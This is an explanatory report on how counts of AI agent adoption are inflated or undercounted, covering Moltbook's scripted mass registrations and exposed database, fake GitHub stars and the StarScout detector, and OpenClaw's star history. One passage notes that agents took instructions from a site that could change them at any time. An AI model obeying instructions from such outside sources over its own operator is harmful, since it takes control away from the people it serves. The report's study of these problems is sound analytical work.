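# Measuring AI agent adoption when usage figures are easily inflated

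## What an adoption figure counts

An AI agent is software in which a language model works in a loop, choosing actions and using tools until a task is done. An agent with access to a mail account can send an email, not just draft it as a chatbot would. People and companies run agents to write code, answer customers, manage files and, increasingly, move money. An operator is a person or organisation that runs one or more agents.

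Nobody takes a census of agents or their operators, so anyone measuring adoption has to rely on by-products of use. These include website registrations, stars on a code repository, package downloads, payments, survey answers, and tokens, the units of text (roughly a short word or part of one) by which providers measure and bill model use. Most of these counts are easy to inflate, and some are inflated by accident. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, reported 1.5 million registered agents in early 2026, but a registration shows only that a sign-up request went through. Other counts miss most of the real use.

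### Which software counts as an agent

The word "agent" has no settled meaning. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found that even the leading AI companies define it differently. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic reserves the word for systems whose models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". A program that passes each night's customer complaints through a language model in three fixed steps and files the replies would fit OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's, because a programmer rather than the model chose the steps.

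Stricter definitions also cause problems. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, sets four conditions: the software keeps its state between interactions, plans several steps, calls outside tools, and can act without a person approving each step. These conditions exclude plain chatbots and older automation with no language model. But Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, points out that autonomy depends on how a user configures a system. A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code can stop for permission or carry out many steps from one prompt. On a strict reading of the fourth condition, changing one setting removes the same program from the count.

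OpenClaw, which recurs in the figures for 2026, is an open-source personal AI agent that takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published it in November 2025, and it became popular early the next year. Because each copy runs on the user's own machine, outsiders have had to judge its spread from indirect measures.

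### What "adoption" can mean

Suppose a small accounting firm opens twelve agent accounts while trying out a service. In one week, only three of the agents do anything, and they process 40 of the firm's 400 invoices. A newspaper could report the firm's adoption as twelve accounts, three active agents, one operator, 40 completed tasks, or a tenth of the week's invoicing, and each number would be true.

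A running total of accounts falls only when someone deletes an account, so it still includes people who gave up after an afternoon. A count of active agents depends on the period measured. An agent that works once a month counts as active in every monthly figure but in few of the daily ones. The share of work done by agents is closest to what an economist wants to know, but it is the hardest to get because it requires measuring all the work, including work that no agent touched.

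The choice of unit can affect an adoption figure more than fraud does. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), compares three surveys from the end of 2025 that cover AI in general, including ordinary chatbots. About 18% of US firms had adopted AI, about 41% of the workforce used generative AI at work, and 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. Much of the spread comes from differences in firm size. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of the workers, and the largest firms have the highest adoption rates. When such a firm reports adopting AI, all its employees count toward the 78%, including those who have never used a chatbot. Allen treats that number as an upper bound on access to AI tools at work.

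Adoption figures fall further when only frequent users are counted. In the workers' survey, 41% had used generative AI at work at all, 35% had used it in the previous week, and 12% had used it daily.

### From a reported count to real operators

A single line of bookkeeping connects a published figure to the number of people or organisations behind it:

R = c × d × A + X

R is the published count. A is the actual number of operators. The term d is the average number of units, such as accounts or downloads, that each operator's use generates. The term c is coverage, the share of those units that the counter records. X is the number of recorded units that don't come from real use.

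For example, a hypothetical platform might have 10,000 operators with 5 accounts each, or 50,000 accounts in total. Its counter records 80% of these, or 40,000. It also records 60,000 idle accounts opened by a script. The reported count is 0.8 × 5 × 10,000 + 60,000 = 100,000.

A reader who takes that for a head-count is out by a factor of ten. The scripted accounts are the scandal, yet deleting every one of them leaves 40,000, still four times too many. Dividing by five accounts per operator gives 8,000, which is too few, because one real account in five never reached the counter. Only after a further division by 0.8 does the true 10,000 come back. In general:

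A = (R − X) / (c × d)

The identity is true by construction, but a published figure gives only R, so an investigator has to estimate the other four terms. Errors in some of these estimates matter more than errors in others. If an investigator puts the scripted accounts at 70,000 when there are 60,000, the estimate of operators drops from 10,000 to 7,500, so overestimating X by a sixth makes A a quarter too low. The same relative error in X distorts A more when X is a larger share of the total.

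Errors can also cancel out. With 20% coverage, five accounts per operator and no scripted accounts, the same platform would report the correct figure of 10,000, but only by luck. If its engineers then doubled the coverage, the count would double even if there were no new users.

The terms vary widely from one counter to another, so two counts of the same software can disagree badly. *ADK Arena* (2026) compared 51 frameworks, the code libraries developers use to build agents, on four signals in April 2026. Two frameworks, Pydantic AI and CAMEL AI, had almost the same number of stars (bookmarks from users of the code-hosting site GitHub), about 16,700 and 16,800. But Pydantic AI had 23.4 million downloads a month from the main registry of Python packages, more than 170 times CAMEL AI's roughly 135,000. Pydantic AI also led by about ten to one in the number of repositories that depend on it,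 and by about five to one in mentions in other projects' dependency files.

*ADK Arena* treats stars as a sign of community interest and downloads as a sign of production use. The identity is a reason to be more cautious about both. A GitHub account can star a project only once, while one company's servers can download a package thousands of times, so d is capped for stars but not for downloads. Coverage also differs, because business users rarely star the libraries their suppliers provide. *ADK Arena* found that newer frameworks from large vendors, such as Google's, have many downloads but few stars.

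### Where the errors come from

Five kinds of error account for most of the distance between R and A.

- Fabrication: somebody creates units in order to raise the number. Merchants sell GitHub stars, usually in batches of 50 or 100, as He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2026), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, describe. Such units go into X.
- Automated activity: machines generate units in the ordinary course of their work, as when a build pipeline downloads a package again each time it tests a program. This raises d if a real operator's agents need the package, and X if not.
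- One operator counted many times: a company that installs an agent on 300 laptops enters the count 300 times. This raises d.
- Changed definitions: the counter begins to record something else under the old name. In November 2025 the US Census Bureau stopped asking firms about AI in "producing goods or services" and asked about "any of its business functions", and the reported rate among manufacturers more than doubled. A change like this can move any term.
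- Lost coverage: real use happens where the counter does not record it. This lowers c.

Lost coverage makes a count too low, and it is easy to overlook because a missing unit leaves nothing to investigate. Stein measured the spread of agent tools partly through downloads of small programs that give agents access to outside services. Those downloads leave out copies from private mirrors, caches and source code, as well as programs that run on somebody else's server. Popularity can widen the gap. In December 2024 a developer published an unofficial tool that connects agents to Google Calendar. Anthropic built a calendar connection into its Claude service the following April, and OpenAI added one to ChatGPT in August. Users of either product could then connect a calendar without a download that any public registry records, so real use could rise while the download count fell.

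Operators can hide their agents as well, often without meaning to. *Agentic Much?* (2026) searched 128,018 GitHub projects for the files that coding agents leave behind and found them in 12,861. In another 2,606 projects, the only trace was a line telling the version-control system to ignore such files, which kept them off the public site. This method misses projects that keep the files out by other means. An analyst who removes only bots and duplicates corrects the errors that make a count too high but still undercounts hidden agents.

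### Who acts on the figures

According to reports that He and colleagues collected, investors and managers use star counts to judge whether a software product is viable, so startups buy stars. Developers also use star counts to choose which open-source code to build on, although earlier research found only a moderate correlation between stars and actual use. For all these readers, an overcount is the more harmful error because it can lead them to put money into a product that few people run or an unsafe package into a company's software.

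Governments have different uses for the figures. Allen lists three questions that need better evidence about adoption: how AI will affect productivity and employment, whether the huge investments in AI infrastructure and AI firms can last, and which sectors are most open to disruption. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) assembled public indicators in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* so that policymakers can track whether AI's effects stay inside the investment boom or spread to jobs and output. They included the Census Bureau's adoption rate but warned that headline rates do not show how intensively people use AI.

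In a trial project with the UK government's financial authorities, Stein's method tracked tools that agents use to make financial transactions. An undercount does more harm here than an overcount, because a regulator who misses half the agents that can move money may learn of them only when something goes wrong, while counting some agents twice wastes only a little effort. Stein also fits exponential curves to monthly downloads to estimate doubling times. Extending such a curve assumes that coverage and units per operator stay constant, and inflation can distort the growth rate as well as the level of adoption.

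Researchers also test their own measures against these counts. *AgentPulse* (2026), a framework for scoring agents, compared its ranking of 35 agents with GitHub stars, questions on the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, and installs of VS Code editor extensions. Only 11 of the agents had an extension, so the comparison counted the other 24 as having zero installs. *AgentPulse* acknowledges that the resulting correlation of 0.44 mostly reflects which agents had an extension. A high correlation with stars would also have been weak evidence, because a ranking that matches inflated counts shares their errors.

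### Campbell's law

The American psychologist Donald Campbell stated as a law in the 1970s that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. A study of fake stars by He and colleagues opens with this law. In one of Campbell's own examples, private contractors in Texarkana were paid according to pupils' gains on a test, and they taught pupils the answers to items on it. The scores stopped measuring what the pupils knew, and the teaching got worse.

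Campbell also compared Chicago's election results with its census returns. Elaborate safeguards protected the votes and very few protected the census, yet people in the region trusted the census more. Campbell thought they were right, because votes decided jobs, money and power, while until recently nobody had used the census for political decisions, so few people had reason to tamper with it. By the same reasoning, a measure of agent use should be less distorted than a star count as long as investors aren't asking about it.

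The law is about motive, but the effort needed to inflate a count matters too. Opening an account, reporting a bug or contributing code used to take a person anywhere from a few minutes to an afternoon, which limited how far anyone would go to pad a count. Software that can sign up, post and submit code on its own removes most of that limit. Counts can also be wrong when nobody is trying to inflate them. For example, a build pipeline may download a package ten thousand times, which makes the download figure wrong as a count of users.

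Pressure can also push figures down. Police departments criticized for solving too few crimes left some complaints unrecorded. Allen suspects that the pressure on surveys of workplace AI has changed direction. Soon after chatbots became popular, firms were worried about security, and employees may have been reluctant to admit using them. More recently, senior leaders may feel pressure to report AI use as proof of efficiency. Allen calls for more research on whether the effect is large. If it is, part of the rise in reported adoption since chatbots became popular comes from people being more willing to say they use AI.

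## Moltbook and its 1.5 million registered agents

Moltbook shows how large a registration count can get when software can sign itself up. Matt Schlicht, an AI entrepreneur, launched the site in the last days of January 2026 as a Reddit-style forum where only AI agents would post and humans would watch. Schlicht said publicly that AI had built the site from his idea and that he had written none of the code. A person sent a sign-up link to an agent, usually a copy of OpenClaw, and the agent registered without further help.

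### From launch to sale

Moltbook's front page displayed a running count of registered agents. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that the count passed 150,000 within 72 hours. eWeek's *Inside Moltbook* put it above 1.5 million on 1 February, and *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) put it above 1.6 million four days later. Elon Musk said the launch marked the "very early stages of the singularity".

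The number of posts already looked low beside that total. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* reported a little over 124,000 posts after five days. Even if every post came from a different agent, more than nine in ten of the 1.5 million had never posted.

By 31 January researchers at the cloud-security company Wiz had found that anyone could read Moltbook's database. The site's public web pages contained a key to it, and nobody had switched on the rules that limit what a holder of that key can see. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the database held credentials for 1.5 million agents and a separate table of about 17,000 human owners, or about 88 agents per owner. Wiz concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". Moltbook's team closed the hole within hours of the first report.

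Gal Nagli, the Wiz researcher behind the findings, also claimed in a post on X, cited by eWeek, to have registered 500,000 accounts with a single agent. Huamani, writing a few days later, gives the number as 1 million. *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* (Nolan, 2026) reports him saying he could register a million agents in minutes. The sources do not explain the difference. If the counter included his accounts, they made up between a third and two-thirds of the 1.5 million.

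Despite this, the agent count kept rising, and on 10 March Meta announced that it was acquiring Moltbook, as Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it's acquiring Moltbook* (2026) reported. Meta did not disclose the price. DW reported that Schlicht and his co-founder, Ben Parr, would join Meta Superintelligence Labs. By then the site claimed about 2.8 million agents. TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook* compared that figure with two independent studies that had found far fewer active agents.

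Meta seems to have wanted Moltbook's sign-up system more than its agents. On the discussion site Hacker News, a commenter under mmayberry's *Meta acquires Moltbook* quoted Meta's Vishal Shah on the value of "a registry where agents are verified and tethered to human owners". At the end of April, Moltbook listed 204,940 of its 2,888,068 agents as human-verified, or about 7%.

### Why one person could register a million agents

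Registering an agent took one message to Moltbook's server, with no login. Wiz found no limit on how many agents a person could register, so a short script could keep creating accounts until its operator stopped it. The server also did not check that an AI model was behind an account, so a person with a script could register an "agent" and post under its name.

From 25 February, Moltbook required each new post to pass a maths puzzle meant for machines. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), a University of Passau study, compared the weeks before and after. Posts per day rose by 160%, and the share the site flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6%. Moltbook loosened its rules on following other agents at the same time, so the puzzle may not have caused the rise, but it did not keep spam out.

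Mass registration also happens outside Moltbook. ERC-8004 is a standard for listing AI agents on the Ethereum blockchain and compatible networks. Each listing requires a transaction, but operators can list many agents in one, and *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found that many operators had done so. By 13 May, the registry on the Base network held about 51,000 agents, of which 26.9% had a valid registration file. The share was 29.3% on Ethereum itself and 83.3% on the BSC network.

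### What 88 agents per owner means

The ratio of 88 agents per owner is a mean, so a handful of owners can raise it far above the number a typical owner has. If 16,990 of the 17,000 owners had one agent each and the other ten had about 148,000 each, the average would still be 88. Removing Nagli's accounts alone lowers it to 59 if he registered 500,000, or to 29 if he registered a million.

An owner appears in the database only after claiming an agent, a step that *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes as optional. Accounts created by a script may have had no owner on record. The ratio of 88 therefore divides all registrations, claimed or not, by only the people who had claimed an agent. In the identity R = c × d × A + X, the 88 looks like d, the number of accounts per real operator, but most of it may come from X.

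The distinction matters when someone applies the ratio to a later count. Dividing March's 2.8 million agents by 88 gives about 32,000 owners, but Zerhoudi and colleagues, who collected agent profiles up to 9 March, found 106,916 X accounts with a linked agent. All but eight of those accounts had exactly one.

Zerhoudi and colleagues take this to mean that Moltbook had no bot farms and no operators running several agents together. That goes too far, because X accounts are also easy to create, and an operator with a hundred blank ones would look like a hundred operators. In their data, 71.1% of the owners' X accounts had neither a profile picture nor a description, and the median account had no followers.

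Similar names may also indicate that one operator registered several agents. Among 22,020 agents from the first days, Li found 6,823 that shared a base name with at least two others, such as 167 variations on "coalition_node". Some of these groups probably come from a single operator, but others may not. For example, 125 agents had names built on "Gpt", which many unconnected people could have thought of.

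### From registrations to activity

Several research teams collected Moltbook's posts instead of relying on its registration counter. Li found 55,932 authors up to 10 February, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found 120,811 in the 40 days to 9 March. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) counted 175,036 agents that had posted or commented by 29 March. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found 184,909 in data up to 6 October.

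The October total grew very little after March, and by the end only a few tens of newly active agents appeared each day. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* puts its total at 12% of registrations, based on the old figure of 1.5 million. With 2.8 million registrations, the share is under 7%.

Most of these agents did little. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) examined about half of the posts from the first twelve days and found that 39% of the 46,872 agents had posted at most once, while 7% had posted more than twenty times. In the Passau data, fewer than half of the agents (53,809) had taken at least five actions, counting posts and comments. Of those, 49,891 (92.7%) had stopped before the crawl ended, leaving about 3,900 still active.

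"Stopped" here means silent for more than the last two days of the crawl. An agent that posts twice a week would often be counted as stopped, and so would one that kept reading the forum without writing anything. The end of the crawl was also a bad time to measure this. Around 1 March, Moltbook rewrote the instructions its agents download, telling them not to post merely because some time had passed. An agent that obeyed might well go quiet for two days.

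So 92.7% is better read as the share that had fallen silent than as the share whose owners had given up. The abandonment rate was probably lower, though still high. Of the 629 accounts that Li classed as autonomous in roughly the first ten days, 474 posted nothing in the next few days.

Activity is only slightly harder to fake than registration. In the Passau data, one general forum held 63.4% of all posts, and 64.1% of the posts there were automated commands for creating cryptocurrency tokens, so these commands made up about two-fifths of everything posted on the site. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) reports one spam campaign that peaked at roughly 5,000 posts in a minute.

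### Telling agents from people by their timing

An account that posts may still be a person typing through an agent. Li tried to distinguish such accounts from agents running on their own by using OpenClaw's heartbeat, a timer that periodically wakes an agent to work through a checklist. In its first days, Moltbook instructed agents to visit every four hours or more. An agent running on its own should therefore post at fairly regular intervals, while a person will prompt it at irregular times.

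The measure of evenness is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by their mean:

CoV = σ / μ

An account that posts at gaps of 4, 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours has a coefficient of variation of 0.16. Another with the same four-hour average but gaps of 0.1, 0.2, 12, 0.3 and 7.4 hours has a coefficient of 1.2. Li treats anything below 0.5 as autonomous-leaning and anything above 1.0 as human-leaning.

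By this test, 15.3% of the 9,838 accounts with five or more posts leaned autonomous (about 1,500 accounts), 54.8% leaned human, and 29.9% fell in between. The other 82% of authors had posted too little to classify.

The test can misclassify a fully autonomous agent, because the heartbeat only makes the agent check the site, and it may decide not to post. If it posts at each check with probability p, independently each time, its coefficient of variation is √(1 − p). An agent that posts at half its checks has a coefficient of 0.71, which puts it in the middle group. To be classified as autonomous, it has to post at more than three-quarters of its checks.

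Events on the platform also distort the measure. Li reports that Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours in early February. An agent that otherwise posted every four hours might have nine normal gaps and one of 44 hours. Its mean gap would be 8 hours and its standard deviation 12, giving a coefficient of variation of 1.5, well into the human-leaning range. Li describes removing gaps of under a second but does not mention removing the gap caused by the outage.

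On 5 February the site also shortened the interval between visits from four hours to thirty minutes. An agent with ten four-hour gaps and fifty thirty-minute gaps would score 1.2, again without any human involved.

Li acknowledges having no accounts whose status is known for certain. The main check on the method is the outage, because the site reset every agent's credentials and owners had to reconnect them by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this as evidence that people are behind the irregular accounts.

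The check is weaker than it looks. Accounts that posted regularly also needed a human to reconnect them, so a quick return shows an attentive owner regardless of who wrote the posts. The long gap would also tend to make accounts active before and after the outage look irregular. Elsewhere, Li explains a high autonomous share in the days after the restart by saying that scheduled agents came back before humans did, which contradicts the check.

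Even the timing of the outage is uncertain. The start and end times in Li's methods section are nearly 68 hours apart rather than 44, and Zerhoudi and colleagues recorded a burst of activity on 2 February, when the site was supposedly down.

The Passau study examined the 100 busiest accounts that were still active near the end of the crawl and found that 99 posted irregularly. The median gap between actions for these accounts was under four minutes. The busiest account had taken 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, and 26% of all gaps in the group were shorter than one second, which is too short for a person to have been typing.

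Unlike Li, Zerhoudi and colleagues count comments as well as posts and call an account irregular if it scores 0.7 or higher, so not all of their 99 irregular accounts would fall in Li's human-leaning group. But irregular timing doesn't show that a human runs an account. A script that sent a hundred posts two seconds apart and repeated the burst a day later would pass Li's one-second filter and score about 14, which would rank it among the most "human" accounts on the site.

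Li left comments out of the calculation partly because four accounts, which Li attributes to a coordinated bot farm, would have distorted it. Those accounts wrote 32.4% of all the comments in the early data, nearly all on a single day and often within seconds of each other. The spam campaigns that 10a Labs found consisted of posts, which Li kept in the calculation.

Regular timing is fair evidence of a schedule, but a simple script that repeats an advert every four hours would look the same as an agent. Irregular timing could come from a person, a script that posts in bursts, or an agent that often has nothing to post. *Manufactured Authenticity* (Long and Huang, 2026), a study of cryptocurrency launches, uses only the safer inference from Li's idea, that regular timing is consistent with automation.

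The 54.8% is therefore not a reliable share of accounts under human control, and the 15.3% is neither a minimum nor a maximum for the number of real agents. The same caution applies to Li's most quoted result, that none of six viral themes, including AI consciousness and a crab-themed religion, began with a clearly autonomous account. People may well have started these themes, but a high coefficient does not prove it.

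### What the real agents did

Some of the traffic came from language models following instructions. In the first days, 17.2% of content contained phrases such as "my human", which Li traced to the file that Moltbook gave its agents. People or simple scripts would have had little reason to use such phrases so widely.

Changes to the instructions provide better evidence. Zerhoudi and colleagues recovered 41 archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files and compared behaviour before and after each change. After the March rewrite told agents not to post just because time had passed, daily posts fell by 48%, from about 33,900 to 17,600. The size of the effect is uncertain because the study had only four days of data after the change and posting had been unusually heavy the week before.

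Limits on newcomers had a larger effect. On 8 February the site capped what an agent could do in its first 24 hours, and the average number of first-day actions dropped from 33 to 4. This drop is weaker evidence about agents, because a server-enforced limit also stops a crude script.

Agents mostly ignored advice. The files had long encouraged them to upvote good posts, yet 97.3% of comments received no upvotes. When Moltbook made upvoting a step in the checklist, the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%. Agents also rarely had lasting exchanges. Among authors, 91.4% never commented in their own threads, and only 3.3% of the pairs that interacted did so in both directions.

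It is also unclear how much of this activity people wanted. 10a Labs uses the term "delegated agency" for agents that act continuously within a personality and rules that a human wrote. *Behind the Prompt* points out that outsiders cannot see those instructions. An agent that posts about philosophy every half hour may be doing exactly what its owner asked, or its owner may have forgotten it is running.

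Still, tens of thousands of people appear to have connected an agent to a site that could change the agent's instructions at any time. For a regulator worried about agents taking orders from strangers, that is more useful to know than the number of registered agents, even though it is unclear how many of the owners' accounts were genuine.

Moltbook's figures also leave out every agent whose owner never sent it the link. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* describes posting there as a sideline for agents that otherwise work as personal assistants or coding tools. An OpenClaw agent that spent February sorting its owner's email but never joined Moltbook was in real use, yet it would not appear in any count of Moltbook accounts or posts.

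## GitHub stars and the rise of OpenClaw

In early March 2026, OpenClaw passed 250,000 stars on GitHub and overtook React, a long-established library for building web pages. Tianzhou writes in *OpenClaw Surpasses React to Become the Most-Starred Software Project on GitHub* that the whole climb took under four months.

### What a star records

Anyone with a GitHub account can star a project by clicking a button on its page, and can remove the star later. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (Shen, Sood and Weitzel, 2026) mentions several reasons for starring a project, including bookmarking it, showing approval to followers and supporting its maintainer. None of these requires running the software.

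Stars also bring publicity. When a user stars a project, the star shows up in their followers' news feeds, and a burst of stars probably helps a project onto GitHub's trending page. GitHub doesn't readily show how many people visit a project, so the star count is the popularity figure that outsiders see.

Some investors run automated searches for fast-growing projects. *Inside GitHub's Fake Star Economy* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the venture capital firm Redpoint found a median of 2,850 GitHub stars among startups raising seed money, usually a company's first serious outside investment. That many stars would cost $285 at ten cents each.

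### The market for stars

In July 2024, He and colleagues found merchants selling GitHub stars for $0.10 to about $2 each, with delivery times from "instant" to a month. Saxena, writing in April 2026, gives a range of $0.03 to $0.85.

Projects also get stars without paying cash. On exchange sites such as GitStar, users star each other's projects. Some companies reward people for starring their projects; the makers of the OceanBase database, for example, offered gifts. GitHub's rules forbid these practices, and He and colleagues count the resulting stars as fake.

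Stars given in exchange for rewards can come from real people with ordinary accounts. *We Scanned 100 AI Repos on GitHub. Here's What We Found* (TrustStar, 2026) describes a cryptocurrency project, QuipNetwork, that gave people five points towards its tokens for each star. Its software libraries were in languages with quite different users, yet all ended up with between 11,200 and 11,700 stars, about 11,000 of them within 48 hours. Two of its projects that the offer excluded had two stars each. TrustStar makes a tool for checking stars, so it has an interest in finding abuse, but the matching totals are hard to explain any other way.

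### How StarScout works

A team led from Carnegie Mellon University (He and colleagues) built a detector called StarScout and ran it on a public archive of GitHub activity containing 326 million stars from July 2019 to December 2024. StarScout looks for two patterns that star merchants will find hard to avoid, because they must either use throwaway accounts or have the same accounts star many customers' repositories on a deadline.

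Throwaway accounts produce the low-activity signature. An account matches if it has starred exactly one project and taken at most one other action, on the same project and the same day, such as copying it.

Reused accounts produce the lockstep signature, which has four parameters: a minimum number of accounts n, a minimum number of projects m, a share ρ and a length of time Δt. A group of accounts U and a group of projects R match if

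|U| ≥ n, |R| ≥ m, and each project in R received stars from at least ρn of the accounts in U within some window of length Δt.

In a toy case with n = 3, m = 3, ρ = 0.5 and Δt = 30 days, each project needs stars from at least two of the three accounts, because half of three is 1.5. Accounts a and b star project x on 1 and 9 March, b and c star project y on 2 and 20 April, and a and c star project z on 5 and 30 May. The group matches, even though no account starred all three projects and the three windows fall in different months. If c had waited until July to star z, only two projects would qualify and the group would not match.

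StarScout sets n = 50, m = 10, ρ = 0.5 and Δt = 30 days, so each of ten or more projects must get at least 25 stars from the group within a month. Checking every possible group is infeasible with 326 million stars, so StarScout uses CopyCatch, a method that Facebook deployed against fake Likes. CopyCatch starts from a seed project, adjusts the time window, and keeps the largest matching group it can find. This is fast but can miss groups.

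StarScout ignores any project with fewer than 50 suspected fake stars, the smallest batch usually sold. One merchant on the team's list sold as few as 20, and StarScout would miss an order that small.

Fake accounts also star well-known projects to look normal, so a last filter is meant to exclude popular projects that never bought stars. It keeps a project only if, in at least one month, the project received more than 50 suspected fake stars and these made up more than half of that month's total. Suspected fakes must also exceed 10% of all the stars the project has ever received.

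### What StarScout found

StarScout flagged 6.0 million stars in 26,254 projects before filtering. After filtering, 3.81 million stars remained, about 1.2% of all stars in the archive. They came from 301,000 accounts and were spread across 18,617 projects. Press accounts and the study's own introduction tend to pair the six million stars with the 18,617 projects, which combines figures from before and after filtering. The problem is more widespread among popular projects. In July 2024, one in six of those that gained at least 50 stars had a suspected campaign.

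To see how much StarScout misses, He and colleagues tested it on a malware operation documented in Check Point Research's *Stargazers Ghost Network*. StarScout caught 688 of the operation's 847 projects (81%) and 11,903 of its 15,672 accounts (76%). A startup buying stars from a merchant with more realistic accounts might be harder to catch.

False accusations are harder to measure, because nobody outside GitHub can prove that a given star is fake. The team checked how many flagged projects and accounts had disappeared by January 2025, reasoning that GitHub removes fraud. After filtering, 90% of the projects and 57% of the accounts were gone, compared with 5% and 4% in random samples. This is strong evidence that StarScout finds malware, but weaker evidence that it is right about a startup it flags for buying 500 stars, since GitHub may remove the stars and leave the project up.

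The low-activity signature did poorly without the filter. Only 14% of the projects it flagged had disappeared, compared with 82% for the lockstep signature. *Weaponizing the Commons* (2026), a later scheme for detecting abuse on GitHub, uses StarScout to detect fake stars, so it misses the fake stars that StarScout misses.

Most of the deleted projects had names that suggested pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots. He and colleagues sorted a sample of the 1,783 remaining projects by hand and found that 16.6% were AI projects, second to spam and phishing at 22.6%. That works out to roughly 300 AI projects among the 18,617, although some of the deleted projects may also have involved AI. Of the 78 suspected projects that reached GitHub's trending page, 25 were AI projects, the largest group.

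### Whether bought stars bring users

He and colleagues also tracked projects month by month to see whether fake stars attracted real ones. A 1% rise in real stars went with 0.36% more real stars the next month. A 1% rise in fake stars went with 0.07% more real stars the next month and 0.03% more the month after. After that, a larger stock of fake stars went with slightly fewer new real ones. Buying stars therefore seems to help for less than two months. This doesn't prove that buying stars does harm later, because developers who buy them may also be more likely to neglect their projects.

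Shen and colleagues ran an experiment. They chose 100 packages at random from 622 Python packages added to the language's main public registry in the last week of April 2023. People in the researchers' network starred all 100, and 25 of those also got 50 bought stars each. The median project gained 69 stars among those with bought stars and 20 among the rest.

At five dates up to October, the researchers found no significant difference in downloads, code contributions or reported bugs between the packages with extra stars and the rest. The bought stars all came from accounts about three weeks old, and most of the stars later disappeared.

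A second experiment raised download counts, which record all requests for a package's files, including automated ones. A script downloaded each of 4,823 randomly chosen packages 100 times, and 19,142 others served as a comparison. The registry's data counted the script's downloads as human. A month later the median treated package was 75 downloads ahead, and the gap stayed at 72 to 75 for four months. If the higher number had attracted users, the gap would have widened. The estimate is consistent with at most about 15 extra downloads per typical package over the whole period.

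The experiment can't rule out large effects on averages, however, because a few hugely popular packages dominate them. It also bought only small numbers of stars, and it doesn't show what happens when an unknown project suddenly shows 5,000 stars or when a coding agent with little human supervision picks the package. At the scale tested, bought stars raised the count but brought no users, so a star total that includes them overstates current adoption and is no better at predicting later adoption.

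### OpenClaw's star history

OpenClaw's first commit (a saved change to its code) dates from 25 November 2025. *ASTELD* reports that its star count stayed nearly flat until a sharp rise from 29 January 2026. The climb must have started a little earlier, because an unofficial tally, AI Hackers' *OpenClaw claims*, puts the count at 89,786 that day, with a rise of 16,338 the next. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, recorded 196,000 stars in mid-February. In March a craze in China boosted star growth again, and *ASTELD* reports that traffic from the country rose more than fifteenfold in a month.

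Growth then nearly stopped. The project had about 388,000 stars by 26 August, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026). The latest reading, from Trendshift's *openclaw/openclaw* (2026), is 394,500 on 15 November. The table adds readings from OpenClaw's GitHub page (2026) and Star History's *openclaw/openclaw* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Stars | Average gain per day since the row above | Source |
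|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January | 106,124 | – | AI Hackers |
| 15 February | 196,000 | 5,600 | Willison |
| 17 April | 359,370 | 2,700 | OpenClaw |
| 19 May | 372,800 | 420 | Star History |
| 26 August | 388,000 | 150 | GitHub |
| 15 November | 394,500 | 80 | Trendshift |

### Why a detector would misfire on OpenClaw

Nobody appears to have published an audit of the accounts that starred OpenClaw. StarScout's data stop eleven months before the project began. Running StarScout on OpenClaw now would produce a lot of flags whether or not the stars were fake.

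Someone who isn't a programmer might hear in February that an assistant can answer WhatsApp messages, open a GitHub account to look at OpenClaw, star it, and never come back. That behavior matches StarScout's low-activity signature. If a tenth of OpenClaw's stars came from such people, StarScout would flag about 39,000 sincere stars. The 50-star cutoff would not help because it only protects small projects.

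These one-time visitors would not match the lockstep signature, but enthusiasts could. More than 50 projects derived from or inspired by OpenClaw appeared within three months. Fifty fans who starred the same ten as they came out would look like accounts a merchant uses to deliver purchased stars. He and colleagues rely on earlier research showing that lockstep rarely forms naturally, but that research did not cover a craze of this size.

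The final filter would probably not label OpenClaw a campaign, even if the project had bought stars. OpenClaw gained about 144,000 stars between 30 January and early March. A buyer could have added 40,000 of them, spread evenly, and they would still have made up well under half of any month's total.

Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Ecosystem Health*, met the same difficulty with 15 older agent frameworks. They flag a star as anomalous if at least two of these are true: the account was no more than seven days old, its profile was blank, or the project received 50 or more stars in the same hour. This test flags 27.7% of the stars of Langflow, a visual tool for building agents, and 16.8% of those of AutoGPT, an early agent that went viral in April 2023.

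AutoGPT averaged about 155 stars an hour that month, three times the threshold for a burst. Almost any star given in such a month therefore has one of the test's two suspicious signs, and a blank profile is enough to add the other. OpenClaw averaged over 230 stars an hour in the first half of February, so the test would work no better there.

AutoGPT's burst of stars looks more like the work of ordinary users, about a quarter of whom never fill in their profiles, than of bots with blank profiles, though Zhang and colleagues don't draw this inference. Blank profiles account for 27.6% of the project's stars, and 60.7% of its stars arrived in burst hours. If those two facts were unrelated, 16.8% of stars would show both, which is the share the test flagged. A burst made by bots with blank profiles should have pushed the overlap higher. This comparison would not detect bots with completed profiles.

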